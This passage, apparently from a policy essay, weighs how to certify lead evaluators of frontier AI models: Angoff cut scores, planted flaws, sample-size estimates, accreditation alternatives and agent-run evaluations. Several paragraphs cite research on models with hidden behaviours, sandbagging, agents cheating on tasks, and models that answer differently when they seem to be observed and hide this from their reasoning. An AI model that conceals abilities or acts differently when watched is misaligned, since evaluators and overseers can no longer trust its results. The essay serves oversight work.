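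Candidates must not be able to pass by calling everything a flaw, because an evaluator who avoids accidents by rejecting every test environment would never finish an evaluation. The examiners could limit each candidate to 40 reports for the exam's 30 flaws and include one sound setup that she should approve.

### Setting the cut score

A certifier should not set a pass mark at 80% just because it is a round number. Expert panels often set pass marks by the Angoff method. Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) explains that the method starts from a candidate with only the minimum knowledge and skill needed for the job. Each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. The certifier averages the experts' estimates for each item and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

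A panel's averages for the ten-flaw test might look like this:

| Planted flaw | Chance that a just-competent candidate finds it |
|---|---|
| The environment has a route to the internet | 0.95 |
| A file that the agent can read contains the answers | 0.90 |
| The setup runs the wrong version of the model | 0.90 |
| Someone chose the prompt using the final test questions | 0.85 |
| A broken tool makes one task impossible | 0.85 |
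| A low computing cap stops the agent early | 0.80 |
| The grader counts refusals as inability | 0.75 |
| The logs leave out failed runs | 0.75 |
| Some questions have been on a public website | 0.70 |
| One of the model's safety filters is still on | 0.55 |
| Total, and so the cut score | 8.00 |

*Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* describes how a panel of 16 nursing professors set pass marks for practice versions of South Korea's nursing licence examination. A panel of that size can produce a fairly stable average that is still wrong. Even experts find it hard to imagine someone who is only just competent, and frontier evaluators have trained few beginners to draw on. The certifier should therefore give the test to working evaluators before fixing the pass mark, and reconsider if those whose work is trusted by colleagues do badly.

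Raising the passing score from 24 to 26 out of 30 would reduce the chance of passing from 61% to 26% for a candidate who finds 80% of flaws. It would also raise the failure rate from 3% to 18% for candidates who find 90%. The higher score might make sense for a biology lead whose error could contribute to an epidemic, provided there were enough good candidates to fill the role after rejecting some of them.

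### Flaws that nobody planted

All ten flaws in the table are already known, and candidates will study lists of them. A candidate could learn to find 90% of the known flaws and still miss most new ones.

Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. *AuditBench* (2026), the closest parallel in AI research, describes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, to measure how well an AI investigator could uncover them with different tools. Some of the models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour when questioned. A more capable model might not, so success with the easy ones would be weak evidence that an investigator could uncover what a more capable model was hiding. The usefulness of each tool also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model.

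Examiners could use real mistakes from the incident panel. Each sitting could include a few discovered since the last syllabus, and the certifier could report scores on these separately. If candidates scored 90% on the familiar flaws and 50% on the recent ones, the test would mostly be rewarding preparation. Separate groups could also plant flaws without telling each other, so that one organisation's blind spot did not shape the whole test.

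### How long proof would take

The strongest evidence for the certificate would be a fall in serious misses, meaning dangerous abilities that an evaluator reported as absent and that someone later discovered. Suppose that five come to light each year and that certification halves the number. The years of data needed on each side of the change are roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

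where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates before and after. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 5 and 2.5,

n ≈ 7.84 × 7.5 / 6.25 ≈ 9.4

so a clear result would take roughly nine years of data before certification and nine after. Nobody has kept such a record so far. Over 18 years the models and the tests would also change so much that the two periods would hardly be comparable.

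Even five a year may be optimistic. At the earlier example's rate of one visible failure about every 67 years, the same formula gives more than 3,000 years on each side.

Blind re-evaluation could give an answer much sooner. A second team tests the same model without knowing what the first team found or whether the first team's lead had a certificate. If uncertified teams missed 30% of known dangerous abilities and certified teams missed 15%, about 120 cases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Twelve teams in each group could reach that number by testing ten models each, though in practice they would need somewhat more cases because results from the same team tend to resemble each other. Small exercises cannot answer the question. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten altered models and a single team of testers, which was too few to estimate how often testers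 detect a hidden ability.

Better evaluators may be more likely to apply, so certified teams could do better even if certification taught them nothing. If more people applied in the first year than examiners could handle, the certifier could make the comparison fairer by assigning places by lottery. The applicants who lost would form the comparison group that the American crane studies lacked.

Agreement between teams is a weaker measure but needs no known answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Raw agreement can mislead when dangerous models are rare. Imagine that two teams judge 100 models and each calls ten dangerous, but they agree on only three of those. They also agree that 83 are safe, so they agree on 86% of models. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

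κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the actual agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Two teams that each picked ten models at random would agree on 82%, so κ = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.2. That is poor, since 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Teams can also agree because they all miss the same thing. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had AI auditors from three companies check 40 records of other agents' work for cheating. All 120 verdicts were "no cheating." Auditors that never noticed cheating would have produced the same result, so the researchers also gave them five records known to contain it. The auditors reliably caught the obvious cases.

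### Alternatives to certifying people

A certificate for individuals is one of several ways to keep out incompetent evaluators, and some of the others are cheaper.

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify leads | The illustrative scheme | It tests what a person can do | It has no effect on access or scope |
| Accredit firms | Singapore's programme for AI testers | It can cover security, finances and quality checks | A good firm can assign a weak evaluator |
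| Qualify teams | The European Code | A biologist and a programmer can each supply half the skill | Teams change, and credentials are weak evidence |
| Approve evaluators case by case | Developers' usual practice | The choice can fit the model | The developer usually makes it |
| Require disclosure of methods | Reports that state methods and assumptions | It is cheap and excludes nobody | Readers need the expertise to spot a bad method |

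AI Verify Foundation planned to open its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in the third quarter of 2026. The programme assesses firms' technical competence, finances and capacity. It charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the programme should help companies that want outsiders to look for weaknesses in their AI products before release. The foundation warns that accreditation covers a defined scope and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

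According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that sets standards for independent verification organisations, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. The first is a version of Senate Bill 813, which had stalled the year before.

Some firms that advocate accreditation would benefit from it. Desai (2026), whose company sells accredited AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* for minimum qualifications for the assessors that the White House accord calls for. She also concedes that neither experience in assurance, her own trade, nor technical skill automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

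That is an argument for judging teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes his view that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. A team standard could check for this match directly, which a certificate for the lead could not do. But every new member would change what the team could do, so someone would have to reassess it often, and the lead is a practical choice for that job.

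Approval is now mostly case by case. Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide when and how deeply to involve outside assessors based partly on the assessors' qualifications. A regulator could make the same decision with less of a stake in the outcome, but it would need its own experts. It would also have to reassess the same people for each new model, whereas a certificate could establish their basic competence once a year.

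The lightest rule would require only disclosure. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that assessors state their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Any certified lead should do the same. Other experts could then spot a weak test, provided they had time to read the report and the evaluator did not have to withhold important details.

Qualification rules cannot fix an evaluation that covers the wrong risks. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* observes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A certified lead evaluator could at least record which risks the developer had excluded from the evaluation.

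A combination would probably work best, like the one British bank regulators use for simulated attacks. Accreditation would cover a firm's security and independence, the certificate would cover the lead evaluator's skill, and disclosure would let outsiders check both.

### Scarcity and exclusion

Requiring certified leads could delay evaluations if too few people were certified. The earlier estimate of 120 outside evaluations a year implied about 11 teams. If each team had five members and only the lead needed a certificate, the scheme would require about 11 certified people instead of 55, though developers' internal teams would also need certified leads. The evaluations could also be used for training. If each took one trainee, and each trainee needed three assignments, 40 people a year could complete the required assignments.

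Too low a pass rate would still do damage. The certifier should begin with a pilot, publish the number of leads in each track and delay any compulsory rule until there are enough of them. In an emergency, an uncertified expert could lead an evaluation if the team disclosed this in its report and a second team repeated the evaluation.

The people most likely to find an unfamiliar danger may be the least interested in getting certified. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a former adviser to President Trump wanted the well-known programmer John Carmack to help evaluate AI. Carmack might do it very well, but he would have no record of supervised assignments. Groves and colleagues add that experienced people may see no point in certification. If they didn't apply, a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner.

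The scheme could let anyone take the tests, with or without a degree. Uncertified researchers could still join teams and publish their own findings. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, because developers' terms of use can expose them to lawsuits or loss of access. That protection should cover uncertified people too, because the scheme needs outsiders who can show when certified evaluators are wrong. CDEI made the similar point, about certifying organisations in other fields, that too high a bar can keep out newcomers who bring better techniques.

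### Control by AI companies

AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so they would strongly influence any examination. Curi reports that some White House officials consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. One lead investigator of an OpenAI incident was married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR said he joined after the investigation had ended.

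Developers could submit flaws and syllabus topics without controlling which ones the examiners used. A levy on developers could pay for the scheme, provided the amount did not depend on who passed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that recent employees of that company take only narrow technical roles. They would also give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on any oversight body's board.

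A certificate would not remove the pressure on evaluators who want to be invited back. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful for this reason. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for developers to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. That would probably protect independence better than a certificate, but a certificate would still help because a lead evaluator who could lose it for signing a distorted report would have a professional reason to refuse.

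### Knowledge that goes out of date

A syllabus can become wrong between renewals. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the research organisation Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they thought the user was, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did so visibly. An evaluator trained to search the reasoning for such remarks could have found none and wrongly concluded that the model treated everyone alike.

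An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a certificate must be general enough to survive changes in the field but precise enough to mean something. To meet both requirements, the illustrative scheme puts statistics and record-keeping, which change slowly, in the core and leaves facts about particular models to the yearly renewal and the incident bulletins.

The examination could also test whether candidates can handle a problem outside the syllabus. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the newsletter fathomai, describes a car company that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No standard test existed, so Rumman Chowdhury's firm had to devise one. Examiners could present a new risk at each sitting and ask the candidate to design a test for it. Marking would take more judgement, and two examiners would sometimes disagree, but skill in designing tests would stay useful for longer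 than knowledge of any one model.

### When AI agents do the testing

AI agents may soon do most of the routine work in an evaluation, which threatens the practical test more than any change of syllabus would. If an agent can find 27 of the 30 planted flaws by itself, every candidate can beat the cut score of 24 by handing in the agent's report. Banning AI altogether would make the test less like the job.

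The certifier could split the practical exam into two parts. In a short part without AI, candidates would show that they understood the basic checks. In a longer part, each candidate would review an agent's finished evaluation in which the examiners had planted mistakes, including false findings, missing tests and perhaps a conclusion stronger than the evidence supported. Candidates would gain marks for the mistakes they caught and lose marks for overruling the agent when it was right.

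The agents need testing too. *Automating ML for Science* suggests a reasonable method, which is to try them on both clean records and records with known cheating. The researchers used auditors from three companies, partly because their usual auditor belonged to the same model family as two of the agents under examination. A certifier could require the same, and repeat the test whenever a developer updated the auditing model. It would have to keep the test cases out of the models' training data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a closed environment in which NIST runs volunteers' models on unseen data. A certifier could build something similar.

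Agents would also make blind re-evaluation much cheaper, since the certifier could repeat a hundred tests without hiring another dozen teams. But copies of one model would probably have the same weaknesses, so a different model or a person should run some of the repeats.

The agents may eventually outperform the people who check them. Scores on the longer exam paper would show when this happened, because candidates who accepted the agent's report would begin to outscore those who tried to correct it. The certifier should then put most of its effort into testing agents, and examine human leads mainly on choosing what to test, disclosing what a developer refused to show them, and stopping a run that has become dangerous.
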